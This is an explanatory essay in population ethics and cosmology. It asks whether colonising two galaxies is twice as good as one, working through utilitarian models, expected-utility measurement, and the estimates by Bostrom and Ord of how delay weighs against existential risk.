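# Is colonising two galaxies twice as good as colonising one? Linear value in resources and the case for safety over speed

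## What does it mean to say that value is linear in resources?

Value is linear in resources when the maximum achievable value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation controls, so that the best outcome achievable with twice the resources is twice as valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, sort moral views by how this maximum grows with resources. Total utilitarianism, one of the simplest axiologies (theories of which outcomes are better than which), holds that an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare in it, whoever has the welfare and whenever they live. If people could live good lives throughout one galaxy, a second galaxy of the same kind would have room for as many again, and the sum would double.

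One might naturally doubt that value is linear in resources. A civilisation that filled one galaxy with happy people for billions of years might seem to have achieved most of what anyone could hope for, so that a second galaxy would add much less value than the first.

The disagreement affects the choice between safety and speed. Delaying advanced technology and space settlement means losing some resources, because the expansion of space slowly carries galaxies out of reach. An existential risk is a risk that Earth-originating intelligent life will go extinct or permanently and drastically lose its potential, so it puts nearly everything at stake. To weigh the certain loss of a few galaxies against a small chance of losing them all, we need to know how much value the few would have added. If value is linear, settling 1 per cent fewer galaxies is exactly as bad as a fall from 100 to 99 per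 cent in the chance of settling any. If the last galaxies add less value than the first, settling 1 per cent fewer is less bad than that fall in probability.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, the research organisation that also published Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, presents his conclusion as being that "risk-neutral totalist utilitarians" should put reducing existential risk first. "Totalist" refers to the sum of welfare and "risk-neutral" to how one values gambles, and linear value requires both.

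### From a galaxy to its value

In this debate, resources are the matter, energy, space and time that a civilisation ultimately has available. Galaxies serve as a rough unit. Real galaxies vary enormously in size, so the question about two galaxies is best read as assuming that all galaxies are the same size.

On a welfare-based view, an uninhabited galaxy has no value in itself. Resources support lives, lives contain welfare, and welfare makes the outcome better. Any of these steps can be nonlinear. Suppose that the number of lives grows as R to the power a, where R is the amount of resources, that total welfare grows as the number of lives to the power b, and that value grows as total welfare to the power c. Value then grows as R to the power abc, so it is linear in resources when abc equals 1. If a and b are 1 and c is ½, doubling the number of galaxies doubles the lives and the welfare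 but multiplies value by only about 1.41. Value can also be linear in resources when some of the steps are not linear, for example if a is 1.25, b is 1 and c is 0.8.

How many lives a stock of resources can support depends on physics and engineering. If minds can run on computers, the limit on lives becomes a limit on computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. An energy supply E therefore allows at most E/(kT ln 2) erasures. This limit is linear in E, but it also rises as T falls, which suggests that the same energy could support more computation in a colder universe. Anders Sandberg and colleagues argued on this ground that a civilisation could compute some 10^30 times more by waiting for the universe to cool.

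Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this assumes waste entropy can be dumped only into the cosmic background radiation. The universe today is full of other systems that can absorb it. A computer uses up negentropy, the gap between a system's present disorder and the maximum it could have, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. On their account, a civilisation gains nothing by waiting before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and fully exploited it. The dispute is about when to use a galaxy, and on either account two equal galaxies used in the same way support twice the computation of one.

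The proportion fails if the computation has to form a single whole. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), a paper on the causal limits of what a spacefaring civilisation could do, considers a calculation spread over many galaxies that must send their results to one place. They would have to do this before the expansion of space isolates them in about 150 billion years, while the universe is still relatively warm. If cold computing is as efficient as Sandberg and colleagues believed, a billion galaxies working together might compute only about as much as one galaxy could in 500 billion years' time. This problem would affect a single vast mind spread over many galaxies, but not separate lives in separate galaxies, since nobody has to collect their results.

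Twice the resources could support more than twice the value, because a larger civilisation gains more from specialisation and trade. For this reason, a note in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls even total utilitarianism only approximately linear, and assumes that these gains level out at very large scales. The assumption looks reasonable for galaxies millions of light years apart, which could exchange little besides information.

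The step from lives to welfare is linear unless new lives go less well as their number grows. That could happen if part of a good life consists in discovering something for the first time, and the truths worth discovering run out. Linearity does not require that a life twice as long contain twice the welfare. If it contains less, a civilisation that used its second galaxy to lengthen the lives of people in the first would get less than double the total welfare. But linearity concerns the best use of resources, and on the total view the civilisation could have created new people instead.

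The remaining step, from welfare to value, is a question of ethics. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas distinguish additive axiologies from non-additive ones. On an additive axiology, the value of a world is the sum of the values that each being in it contributes independently. Total utilitarianism is additive, and each being's contribution is its welfare. A view on which value depends partly on total welfare and partly on average welfare is non-additive. A second galaxy whose people fare exactly as well as those in the first doubles the total but leaves the average unchanged, so the part of the value that depends on the average does not grow.

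### What "twice as good" means

Total utilitarianism ranks two galaxies above one. A ranking does not say by how much, and nobody can lay units of goodness end to end as one does with units of length. The usual remedy is to compare certainties with gambles. On the definition that Moorhouse and MacAskill use, two galaxies are twice as good as one if and only if one galaxy for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two galaxies or nothing. "Nothing" here means extinction: the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Writing v for value,

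v(one galaxy) = ½ × v(two galaxies) + ½ × v(extinction).

With extinction set at zero, it follows that v(two galaxies) = 2 × v(one galaxy).

The same method gives a number to any future that is no worse than extinction and no better than the top of the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign a value of 1 to a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The value of a future in this range is the probability p at which getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future has a value of 0.7 if it is exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 30 per cent chance of extinction.

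The method presupposes that comparisons between gambles obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down:

- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
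- **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

A moral view that treats some futures as incomparable violates completeness, and the question about two galaxies may then have no answer.

Even where the axioms hold, whether two galaxies are "twice" as good as one depends on which outcome has zero value. The axioms fix v only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since those temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Likewise, extinction, one galaxy and two galaxies can have the values 0, 1 and 2 or 10, 11 and 12, and the comparisons between them are the same. In both cases, the step from one galaxy to two is as large as the step from extinction to one. Linearity means that these steps are equal, and setting extinction at zero lets us express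 this as "twice as good".

The definition is about what is good and doesn't settle what people ought to do. Forethought notes that someone can believe a gamble is more valuable than a certainty and still think it wrong to take large risks on other people's behalf.

It also shows why "risk-neutral" has to accompany "totalist". Suppose one person values outcomes by their total welfare, W, and another values them by the square root of W. They rank all certain outcomes identically, because both prefer more welfare, but they disagree about gambles. The first finds one galaxy for certain exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of two, while the second would want about a 71 per cent chance. Both accept total utilitarianism as a ranking, but only the first thinks that two galaxies are twice as good as one.

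*Lessons from economics* explains that economists use "utility" both for a person's wellbeing and for the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. "Linear utility" might therefore mean either that wellbeing grows in proportion to resources or that someone's preferences are neutral towards risk.

Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether gambles can measure welfare. The economist John Harsanyi claimed that two of his theorems, which use von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, justify utilitarianism. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that he may have shown that overall good is a sum of individual utilities, as measured by gambles, but had not connected those utilities with amounts of wellbeing. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) granted that he and Sen had ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but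 he found the defence based on that feature inadequate on normative grounds. Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, sides with Harsanyi. She argues that "wellbeing" had no independent, precise quantitative meaning that the gamble-based measure could fail to capture.

If Greaves is right, someone who uses the square root disagrees about how good two galaxies are, whereas if Sen and Weymark are right, that person may agree that two galaxies contain twice the welfare but dislike risk. Choosing between safety and speed means choosing between gambles, so the gamble-based measure is the relevant one under either reading.

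### Four shapes of value

Four simple formulas show how value might depend on R, now counted in galaxies. Each gives zero value at R = 0. The last column compares one galaxy for certain with a gamble that leads to either two galaxies or extinction, and gives the chance of two galaxies that would make these options equally good.

| Shape | Formula | 1 galaxy | 2 galaxies | 20 galaxies | Chance of two as good as one for certain |
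|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | R | 1 | 2 | 20 | 50% |
| Concave, unbounded | √R | 1 | 1.41 | 4.47 | 71% |
| Bounded | R/(R+1) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 75% |
| Convex | R² | 1 | 4 | 400 | 25% |

The values can be compared only within a row, because each formula has its own unit. The 0.5 in the bounded row doesn't mean that a galaxy is worth half as much under that formula as under the linear one.

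Value is concave in resources when each further unit adds less than the one before. Value that grows as the square root of resources is concave but has no ceiling. Four galaxies are then twice as good as one, and enough galaxies can produce any amount of value. Bounded value has a ceiling. In the example here, the ceiling is 1 and one galaxy already reaches half of it, so no number of galaxies is twice as good as one. Risk-neutral total utilitarianism is unbounded because, according to Forethought's summary of the essay, enough happy people can supply any quantity of value. Convex value, on which each further galaxy adds more than the last, has few defenders. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views very implausible because they imply that a high probability of extinction is worth accepting for a chance of settling space slightly faster.

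Value can have a ceiling and still be almost linear in resources for a civilisation with far too few galaxies to get near that ceiling. If we replace R/(R+1) with R/(R+K), then K is the number of galaxies needed to get halfway to the ceiling. If K is 20 trillion, 20 billion galaxies are 1.999 times as good as 10 billion.

### How many galaxies are within reach

The relevant range of R runs up to the affectable universe, which is everything that a civilisation starting from Earth could still reach or influence. Ord gives it a radius of 16.5 billion light years, measured in today's distances. Light leaving Earth now could never get further, because space beyond that point expands too fast. He estimates that there are about 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space with sides of a million light years, which gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the whole sphere. He rounds this up to 20 billion to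 reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use figures of 20 billion galaxies and 10^22 stars. *A Map of the Universe*, an astronomical survey paper by Gott and colleagues, estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars in total. This is a fifth of Moorhouse and MacAskill's figure but within Ord's range.

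A real civilisation might get much less. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter, about 20 million galaxies. Dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98 per cent of all matter, and Ord doubts that anyone could make much use of either.

At this scale the four formulas give very different values for the same achievement. Suppose an ideal society fills the Milky Way while the other galaxies stay empty. If value is linear in resources, the society achieves one 20-billionth of the value that was possible. With the square root it achieves about one part in 141,000, with R² one part in 4 × 10^20, and with R/(R+1) half.

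## Why does total utilitarianism make two galaxies twice as good as one?

On the total view, two galaxies are twice as good as one, even though an individual's welfare does not double when their wealth does. Economists usually assume that a person's welfare rises more and more slowly with wealth, so an extra thousand pounds helps a poor person more than a rich one. This doesn't imply that total welfare also rises more and more slowly as resources grow.

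The resources of a second galaxy can support new people instead of going to people who already have plenty. The new people get as much out of these resources as the people of the first galaxy get out of theirs.

In *Optimum population size*, Greaves makes this precise with an economic model of how many people should share a fixed stock of resources. Each person's welfare depends only on how much they consume. More consumption always raises welfare, but each further unit adds less, and below a certain level life is so miserable that welfare is negative. She credits Henry Sidgwick with explicitly advocating the total view, and James Meade and Partha Dasgupta with developing its use in economic models.

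### How many people should share a galaxy?

Suppose that N people share R units of resources, and that someone who uses x units has a welfare of ln(x/c). Here ln is the natural logarithm and c is the amount at which welfare is exactly zero. For any given N, equal shares are best, because moving a little from a richer person to a poorer one costs the richer person less welfare than the poorer one gains. Each person then gets x = R/N, and total welfare is

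W = N × ln(R/(Nc)).

Adding a person has two effects. The new person's own welfare, ln(x/c), goes into the sum, but everyone else's share shrinks, which costs them 1 unit of welfare between them. (The derivative of W with respect to N is ln(x/c) − 1.) The total is greatest when the gain just covers the cost:

ln(x/c) = 1, so x = e × c,

where e is about 2.72. The best population is therefore R/(ec), each person has a welfare of 1, and the total is also R/(ec). Doubling R doubles the number of people and the total, while each life goes exactly as well as before.

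The table compares this with a population that cannot grow, taking c as 1.

| Resources | Best population | Total welfare at the best population | Total welfare if 37 people share everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| 200 | 74 | 74 | 62 |
| 400 | 147 | 147 | 88 |
| 800 | 294 | 294 | 114 |

If the population stays at 37, each doubling of resources adds the same 26 units of welfare, so total welfare grows only with the logarithm of resources. If one galaxy gives everyone a welfare of 1, giving the same people 20 billion galaxies raises each person's welfare to about 25. Letting the population grow in proportion to resources instead multiplies total welfare by 20 billion.

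The logarithm isn't essential. For any welfare function w(x), the total is N × w(x), which equals R × w(x)/x. This is highest at the x that yields the most welfare per unit of resources, and that x doesn't depend on R. For a curve like the one Greaves assumes, the best x is where a straight line from the origin just touches the curve, so w(x) = x × w′(x), where w′ is the slope. The maximum total is therefore R times a constant.

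A more sharply curved welfare function lowers the best standard of living, but total welfare stays proportional to R. According to Dasgupta's *Birth and Death*, the stronger the aversion to risk and inequality, the lower the best standard of living, which in the limit falls to the point of zero welfare. In a family of functions that economists often use, where η measures the curvature, the best standard of living x is c × η^(1/(η−1)). This is 4c when η is ½, 2c when η is 2 and about 1.3c when η is 10.

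Total utilitarianism implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Greaves points out that this concerns all conceivable populations, including ones that nobody has the resources to create. People in the best population that a given stock of resources can support needn't have welfare close to zero, though she thinks that each person's consumption is unlikely to be more than a few times the zero-welfare amount.

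The derivation needs c to be above zero. Nakano and Nishimura (2024), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, note that as c shrinks towards zero, the best consumption per person also goes to zero and the best population goes to infinity. There is then no greatest total for a given R. Physics would presumably still limit the population, since any mind needs some minimum of matter and energy. If that minimum is m, at most R/m people can exist, and the greatest total is again proportional to R.

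### Critical levels

Critical-level utilitarianism is one attempt to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On this view, a life contributes its welfare minus some threshold k, so adding a person improves the outcome only if their welfare is above k. As Tarsney and Thomas note, total utilitarianism is the special case in which k is zero.

A second galaxy still doubles the value on a view that subtracts a threshold k from the welfare of each new life, because the threshold reduces the value of every galaxy by the same factor. Since ln(x/c) − k equals ln(x/(c × e^k)), the threshold has the same effect as raising the zero point from c to c × e^k. The best share becomes x = c × e^(1+k), and the greatest value becomes R/(c × e^(1+k)). With k at 1, a galaxy holds 37 per cent as many people as on the total view, each with a welfare of 2 rather than 1.

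Nakano and Nishimura's own model uses a critical level to find how long a line of generations should last. In one case, there is no growth and no discounting of the future, and the generations share a stock of 150 units. A generation that consumes 1 unit is exactly at the critical level. The best plan has 55 generations consuming about 2.7 units each, for a total value of 55.2. This matches the 150/e given by the derivation. With a stock of 300 units, the best plan would have 110 generations and twice the value.

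Another of their formulas covers the case where more resources cannot create more lives. If later generations count for less and the dynasty lasts for ever however much capital it starts with, the value grows only with the logarithm of that initial stock. More capital makes each generation richer but doesn't add generations.

A high critical level can also make a happy future bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of happy but very short-lived beings, whose lifetime welfare might fall below the critical level. Filling a second galaxy with them would then make the outcome twice as bad. This doesn't conflict with linearity, which concerns the best use of resources.

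### Do extra people count?

The argument that two galaxies are twice as good as one has four premises: welfare adds up across people, every life counts equally, the population can grow, and each copy of a good arrangement takes the same amount of resources. Many people would object to the idea that adding people increases the total.

The Crooked Timber blog essay *Utilitarianism* (2026) claims that this was a departure from the classical utilitarians. It says their principle that each counts for one applied to the current population and to the children who would actually be born, "but not to hypothetical additional people who might raise the sum". Under that principle, the people who could live in a second galaxy give us no reason to settle it. The history doesn't settle the ethical question, and it is open to dispute, since Tarsney and Thomas list Bentham and Mill among those who arguably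 endorsed total utilitarianism, with varying degrees of clarity.

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen gave an argument against treating extra happy people as neutral. He compared four outcomes, where each number is a person's welfare and a dash means the person never exists.

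| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

Suppose that adding a happy person never makes an outcome better. D is just A with a happy person added, so D isn't better than A. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, so they are equally good. C and D contain the same three people and the same total, 9, so a utilitarian should think D as good as C, and therefore as good as B. It follows that B isn't better than A either. But B avoids a life not worth living and contains two good lives instead, and Mogensen finds it absurd to deny that this is an improvement. (He wrote that D has a larger total than C, which isn't so, but the argument works just as well if the totals are equal.)

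Another commenter, Lukas Gloor, replied that D can be ranked against C only if the people in them already exist. He thinks either choice is defensible for someone planning the population of an empty planet. This avoids the argument by giving up a single ranking of outcomes that holds regardless of who exists. The question about two galaxies depends on such a ranking, so on Gloor's view it may have no answer.

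### A fixed population and the utility monster

Mogensen also doubted that it is useful to think of value as linear in resources. He assumed that, for a fixed population, value is a strictly concave function of resources. Doubling the population might double the value, but it wasn't clear to him that this amounts to doubling the resources. MacAskill replied that he had been thinking that twice as many people would need twice as many resources.

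They were describing different curves, and the table of 37 people shows how the curves are related. With 100 units of resources, 37 is the best population, but with more resources a larger population does better. Each fixed population's curve touches the straight line R/(ec) at one point and lies below it everywhere else. Value can therefore be concave in resources for every fixed population and still be linear for a civilisation that can choose its population.

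MacAskill added that value might not be concave in resources even for a fixed population, given future technology such as indefinite life extension, at least if wellbeing is proportional to the number of happy years lived. The same derivation then works with years in place of people. Someone who spreads R units over T years gets a welfare of T × ln(R/(Tc)), where c is now the amount per year that gives zero welfare. The best plan is to use ec units a year until they run out, so doubling the resources doubles both the length of the life and its total welfare. This assumes that a happy year adds as much in the millionth century of a life as in the first.

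Average utilitarianism, on which value is welfare per person, might seem clearly not linear in resources. In Greaves's model, its ideal population for a fixed stock of resources R is one person who consumes everything. If that person's welfare is ln(R/c), value grows only with the logarithm of R.

In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill argued that even average utilitarianism is approximately linear, as long as the wellbeing of at least one possible individual is linear in resources. He imagined creating "Mr Utility Monster" and giving him everything. The name comes from Robert Nozick's utility monster, an imaginary being who gets far more welfare out of resources than anyone else. Suppose that H other people have ever lived, with a total welfare of W₀, and that the monster gets m units of welfare from each unit of resources. Average welfare is then

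(W₀ + mR)/(H + 1).

Each further unit of resources adds m/(H + 1), which is tiny but never shrinks, so this is equivalent to the total view up to a constant.

The mathematics is right, but a single mind could not keep using many galaxies after the expansion of space had isolated them, unless it first brought their matter together. It could send a copy of itself to each galaxy, but if the copies count as separate people, each adds to the population as well as to total welfare, and the average levels off at the welfare of one copy. Average utilitarianism may therefore be close to linear only up to the resources one being can use, whereas linearity under total utilitarianism does not require anyone to use more than one galaxy.

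### Does the second copy cost as much as the first?

On Earth, doubling a population can more than double its total welfare or fall well short of doubling it. According to Greaves, welfare per person rises with population at first, because a very small society has to spend its time finding food and cannot support printing, manufacturing or advanced medicine. Later, crowding, pollution and shortages of land bring it down again.

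These effects give a settlement a best size, but a civilisation with many planets can found new settlements instead of letting existing ones outgrow that size. If a settlement of the best size uses S units of resources and has a total welfare of B, then R units support R/S such settlements, with a total welfare of BR/S. As long as R is many times larger than S, total welfare is very nearly linear in R, whatever the returns to scale inside each settlement.

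The argument would fail if the gains from specialisation and trade never ran out, so that the best settlement would span everything we could reach. But galaxies would have little to exchange except knowledge. A discovery in one galaxy could benefit people in all the others, but if useful discoveries eventually run out, a larger civilisation would only make them sooner, which would matter little over many billions of years.

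Copying also requires more of the same raw material, and over short distances the supply is uneven. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) describe a civilisation that has filled the Milky Way and finds only small satellite galaxies nearby, then a wide gap before Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that the universe is roughly uniform at much larger scales, so one group of ten billion galaxies contains about as much raw material as another.

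Settlers would reach the most distant galaxies last, after more of their stars had burned out. These galaxies might well add less value than the Milky Way, but only because they would have fewer usable resources left. Value could therefore be linear in resources but slightly concave in the number of galaxies.

### "Who exactly is worth less"?

Seth Herd, another commenter in Tremlett's symposium, argued more briefly that what is good for everyone has to be a linear sum of what is good for each person: "If the sum is nonlinear, who exactly is worth less than the others?"

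Suppose that value is the square root of total welfare, and that two galaxies have equal populations with equal welfare. If one galaxy alone has a value of 1, both together have a value of 1.41. People in both galaxies still count equally, because an extra unit of welfare adds the same value whoever receives it. The increase of 0.41 doesn't measure how much the people in one particular galaxy count, since either galaxy could be counted second. It is less than 1 because everyone's welfare counts for less than it would if fewer people existed.

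So the answer to Herd's question is "nobody". Counting people equally isn't enough to make the sum linear, but it does rule out theories that give people unequal weights. Nakano and Nishimura mention one such theory, rank-discounted utilitarianism, and object that it makes a generation's weight depend on its rank relative to others in history.

I think many people who find Herd's argument persuasive are relying on a stronger principle. On the square-root view, how much risk it is worth taking to create a good life depends on how many good lives there are elsewhere, even though those other lives make no difference to the person who would be created. Objecting to this means applying separability to gambles as well as to certain outcomes.

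### Finite value can still be linear

Total utilitarianism sets no limit on value, but Sandberg and Manheim argue that any decision can affect only a finite amount of it if our current understanding of physics is broadly right. The affectable universe contains a finite amount of matter, which will eventually be unable to support life, and any region of space can store only a finite amount of information.

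If the world economy grew at 2 per cent a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years. By then, people could at most have settled the Milky Way. Even if all the galaxy's mass were turned into human bodies, with none left for food or air, there would be only about 4 × 10^40 people. In the long run, the matter within reach grows at most with the cube of time, so it can't keep up with exponential economic growth.

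Adding up welfare across beings raises the limit on value but doesn't remove it. Every being that matters morally needs some mass, so only finitely many can exist, and Sandberg and Manheim argue that each can have only a finite amount of value.

Value can be linear in resources and still have a finite maximum, because the resources are finite. If each galaxy adds an amount a, and 20 billion galaxies are within reach, the greatest achievable value is 20 billion times a, and the last galaxy adds as much as the first. If we learned that the affectable universe was twice as large as we had thought, the greatest achievable value would double on the linear view. On a bounded view it would rise by less, and hardly at all if it was already near the bound.

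Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot rule out a mistake in physics, and that any chance of infinite value would make expected value infinite. For someone who takes that chance seriously, a physical limit on resources does not guarantee that expected value is finite, as a limit on value itself would.

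## How did the size of the universe become an argument for safety over speed?

If every galaxy adds as much value as the one before, leaving the galaxies empty for a year loses a great deal of value. Bostrom (2003) worked out how much in *Astronomical Waste*. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although his figures look like an argument for settling space as fast as possible.

### How many lives does a second of delay cost?

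Bostrom looked only at the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs, and took it to contain about 10^13 stars. He used a published estimate that a planet-sized computer running on one star's energy could perform 10^42 operations per second. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10^17 operations per second or less, and he thought that simulating a realistic environment would take little more. The number of simulated people who could live in the supercluster at any one time is therefore

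10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

If 10^38 people could be alive at once, each living for about a century, then a century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so this comes to 3 × 10^28 lives per second. Bostrom gives 10^29, which is about three times too high, but his inputs are so rough that the difference hardly matters.

Bostrom's second estimate assumes only biological humans. If 10^10 of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23. Each second of delay would then prevent about 3 × 10^13 lives, which is consistent with his figure of "over 10^13".

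He also cites a much higher estimate of 10^46 lives per century, based on how fast entropy is increasing in the supercluster. He prefers not to rely on it because it assumes that a civilisation could have used all of the lost entropy productively, which no known technology comes close to doing.

Even on the lowest of these figures, settling the supercluster one second earlier would add more than a thousand lives for every person alive today. Bostrom grants that this seems to be a utilitarian argument for developing technology as quickly as possible.

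### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

The argument so far leaves out the possibility that we never settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years, but Bostrom thought any delay we could realistically affect would last years or decades. We would therefore lose only a tiny part of the future through delay, compared with the loss of nearly all of it in an existential catastrophe. He claimed reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

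He doesn't show how he got this number, but it follows from his other figures. If the supercluster remains usable for a billion years, or 10 million centuries, it could support 10^45 simulated lives in total. One percentage point of risk loses 10^43 of these lives in expectation, as many as would be lost through 100,000 centuries, or 10 million years, of delay. The equivalent delay would be longer if galaxies remain usable for several billion years.

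The table repeats the calculation for his other estimates, and for a single star with 10 billion people.

| Estimate | Lives lost per century of delay | Lives possible in a billion years | One per cent of these lives | Delay that costs as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star, biological humans | 10^10 | 10^17 | 10^15 | 10 million years |
| Supercluster, biological humans | 10^23 | 10^30 | 10^28 | 10 million years |
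| Supercluster, simulated people | 10^38 | 10^45 | 10^43 | 10 million years |
| Supercluster, entropy estimate | 10^46 | 10^53 | 10^51 | 10 million years |

The last column is the same in every row because the number of lives per century affects both sides of the comparison equally. More generally, suppose that a civilisation has a chance p of surviving, and that if it survives it produces value v per year for D years. The expected value is pvD. Waiting for T years in order to raise the chance of survival by Δp changes this to (p + Δp) × v × (D − T), which is an improvement as long as

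T < D × Δp/(p + Δp).

The value per year, v, cancels out. Raising the chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of 1 per cent of D, Bostrom's 10 million years. Raising it from 49 to 50 per cent is worth 2 per cent of D, or 20 million years, because delay loses no value if we go extinct anyway.

Bostrom went further and wrote that if our actions have "even the slightest effect" on the probability of settlement, that effect matters more than any effect on when settlement happens. This isn't strictly true. If D is a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the value, so reducing risk by one part in a trillion wouldn't justify it. But any reduction in risk large enough for us to notice would justify a ten-year delay. Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians can replace "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" with "Minimize existential risk!"

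### What share of the galaxies do we lose each year?

In *Astronomical waste*, a later blog post with the same title as Bostrom's paper, Christiano (2013) used the age of the universe to estimate the fraction of value lost with each year of delay. Since the universe is at least 10 billion years old, he thought its accessible value could not be shrinking by more than about one part in 10 billion per year. If it had shrunk by one part in a million per year throughout its history, practically nothing would be left. This argument gives a rough order of magnitude but not a strict limit, because the rate of loss can change over time.

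Ord calculated from the expansion of space that the affectable universe shrinks in volume by about one part in 5 billion per year, twice Christiano's limit. This amounts to about three galaxies per year. The radius of the affectable universe is 16.5 billion light years and currently shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by about one part in 5.5 billion per year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion.

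Ord estimates that a delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the galaxies within reach, and that a delay of about 50 million years would lose 1 per cent. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20 per cent, and 10 billion years about 80 per cent. After some 150 billion years, we could reach only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together.

If Ord's figure is right, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 50 million years, rather than the 10 million we get by assuming that galaxies are usable for a billion years. If Christiano's is right, it is worth a delay of about 100 million.

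These figures measure different kinds of loss. Bostrom counted the energy that goes unused in a supercluster, and Ord counted the galaxies that become unreachable. Including the unused energy might raise the loss from delay above one part in 5 billion per year. Ord thinks this waste could be insignificant, because stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as starlight. Dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass into light, so a civilisation that could do this on a large scale would lose little by arriving after some of the stars had burned out. If it could use only starlight, the wasted starlight would matter more.

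The rate of loss hardly depends on how fast we can travel. Ord finds that a given delay puts about the same proportion of the galaxies we could have reached beyond our reach, at any travel speed between 2 and 100 per cent of the speed of light. A civilisation with slow spacecraft can reach far fewer galaxies, but it has no more reason to hurry than one with fast spacecraft.

The rate depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which dark energy has a constant density and makes the expansion of space accelerate. If the expansion weren't accelerating, there would be no limit on the number of galaxies we could reach. If dark energy grew denser over time, it would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and civilisation might have much less time. Ord notes that current measurements fit the standard model but don't exclude these alternatives.

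The main danger of a very long delay would probably be going extinct while waiting, rather than losing galaxies. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives the typical lifespan of a species as roughly a million years. If this means that we face a natural extinction risk of about one in a million per year, waiting 10,000 years would reduce our chance of ever settling space by about 1 per cent, while we would lose only 0.0002 per cent of the galaxies. Bostrom's comparison therefore implies that waiting millions of years would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by a percentage point overall, including the risk we would run during the wait, not that such a wait would do almost no harm.

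### Which premises depend on the size of the universe?

The number of stars, the computing power of each star, the speed of the brain and the choice between simulated and biological people determine how many lives are at stake, but they don't affect the choice between safety and speed as long as value is linear in resources. That choice depends on how long galaxies remain usable, how long the delay would be and how much it would change the risk.

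The size of the future matters when we compare protecting it with other goals. Suppose only one more century with 10 billion people were at stake. A percentage point of extinction risk would then mean 100 million lives lost in expectation. That would be terrible, but other problems might matter as much. If 10^28 lives were at stake instead (the table's second row), no benefit to people alive today could come close to the value of removing that risk. Bostrom needs large numbers for his claim that reducing existential risk should take priority over every other goal, including goals that have nothing to do with speed.

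This claim holds even without other galaxies. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord writes the value of the future as the average value per year multiplied by the duration. Either factor could be enormous, and he thinks duration alone justifies a focus on the long term. He expects Earth to remain habitable for roughly a billion more years. If the population stays at 10 billion and each person lives for a century, 10^17 people could live here in that time. One per cent of that is 10^15 lives, over 100,000 times today's population.

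Duration is also the more widely accepted factor. Ord says there is much disagreement about how to value a larger civilisation at a given time. His framework allows for extra people adding less and less value when many others are alive at the same time, as long as value still adds up across time. It doesn't work if each extra person adds less value as the number of people who ever live grows. Bostrom made a related concession that his argument needs only a significant part of what is good to add up across people.

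Bostrom and Ord both count welfare equally whenever it occurs. Ord points to experiments in which people were roughly indifferent about when others receive a benefit, and to moral arguments for treating people equally whenever they live. If instead each year's value counted for 1 per cent less than the last, a one-year delay would lose about 1 per cent of the value of the future, so reducing risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only about one year. Bostrom says that "some degree" of discounting could leave his conclusion intact. He is right that the waste could still be enormous, but only a very low discount rate would leave safety far more important than speed.

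Total utilitarianism rules out this kind of discounting. It also rules out counting only the people who will exist anyway, a view under which Bostrom found that speed matters more.

### Would the galaxies otherwise stay empty?

Counting these lives as lost assumes that nobody else would use the resources. This was one reason Bostrom considered only the Virgo Supercluster. He noted that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that no alien civilisation will have settled much of it before we could get there.

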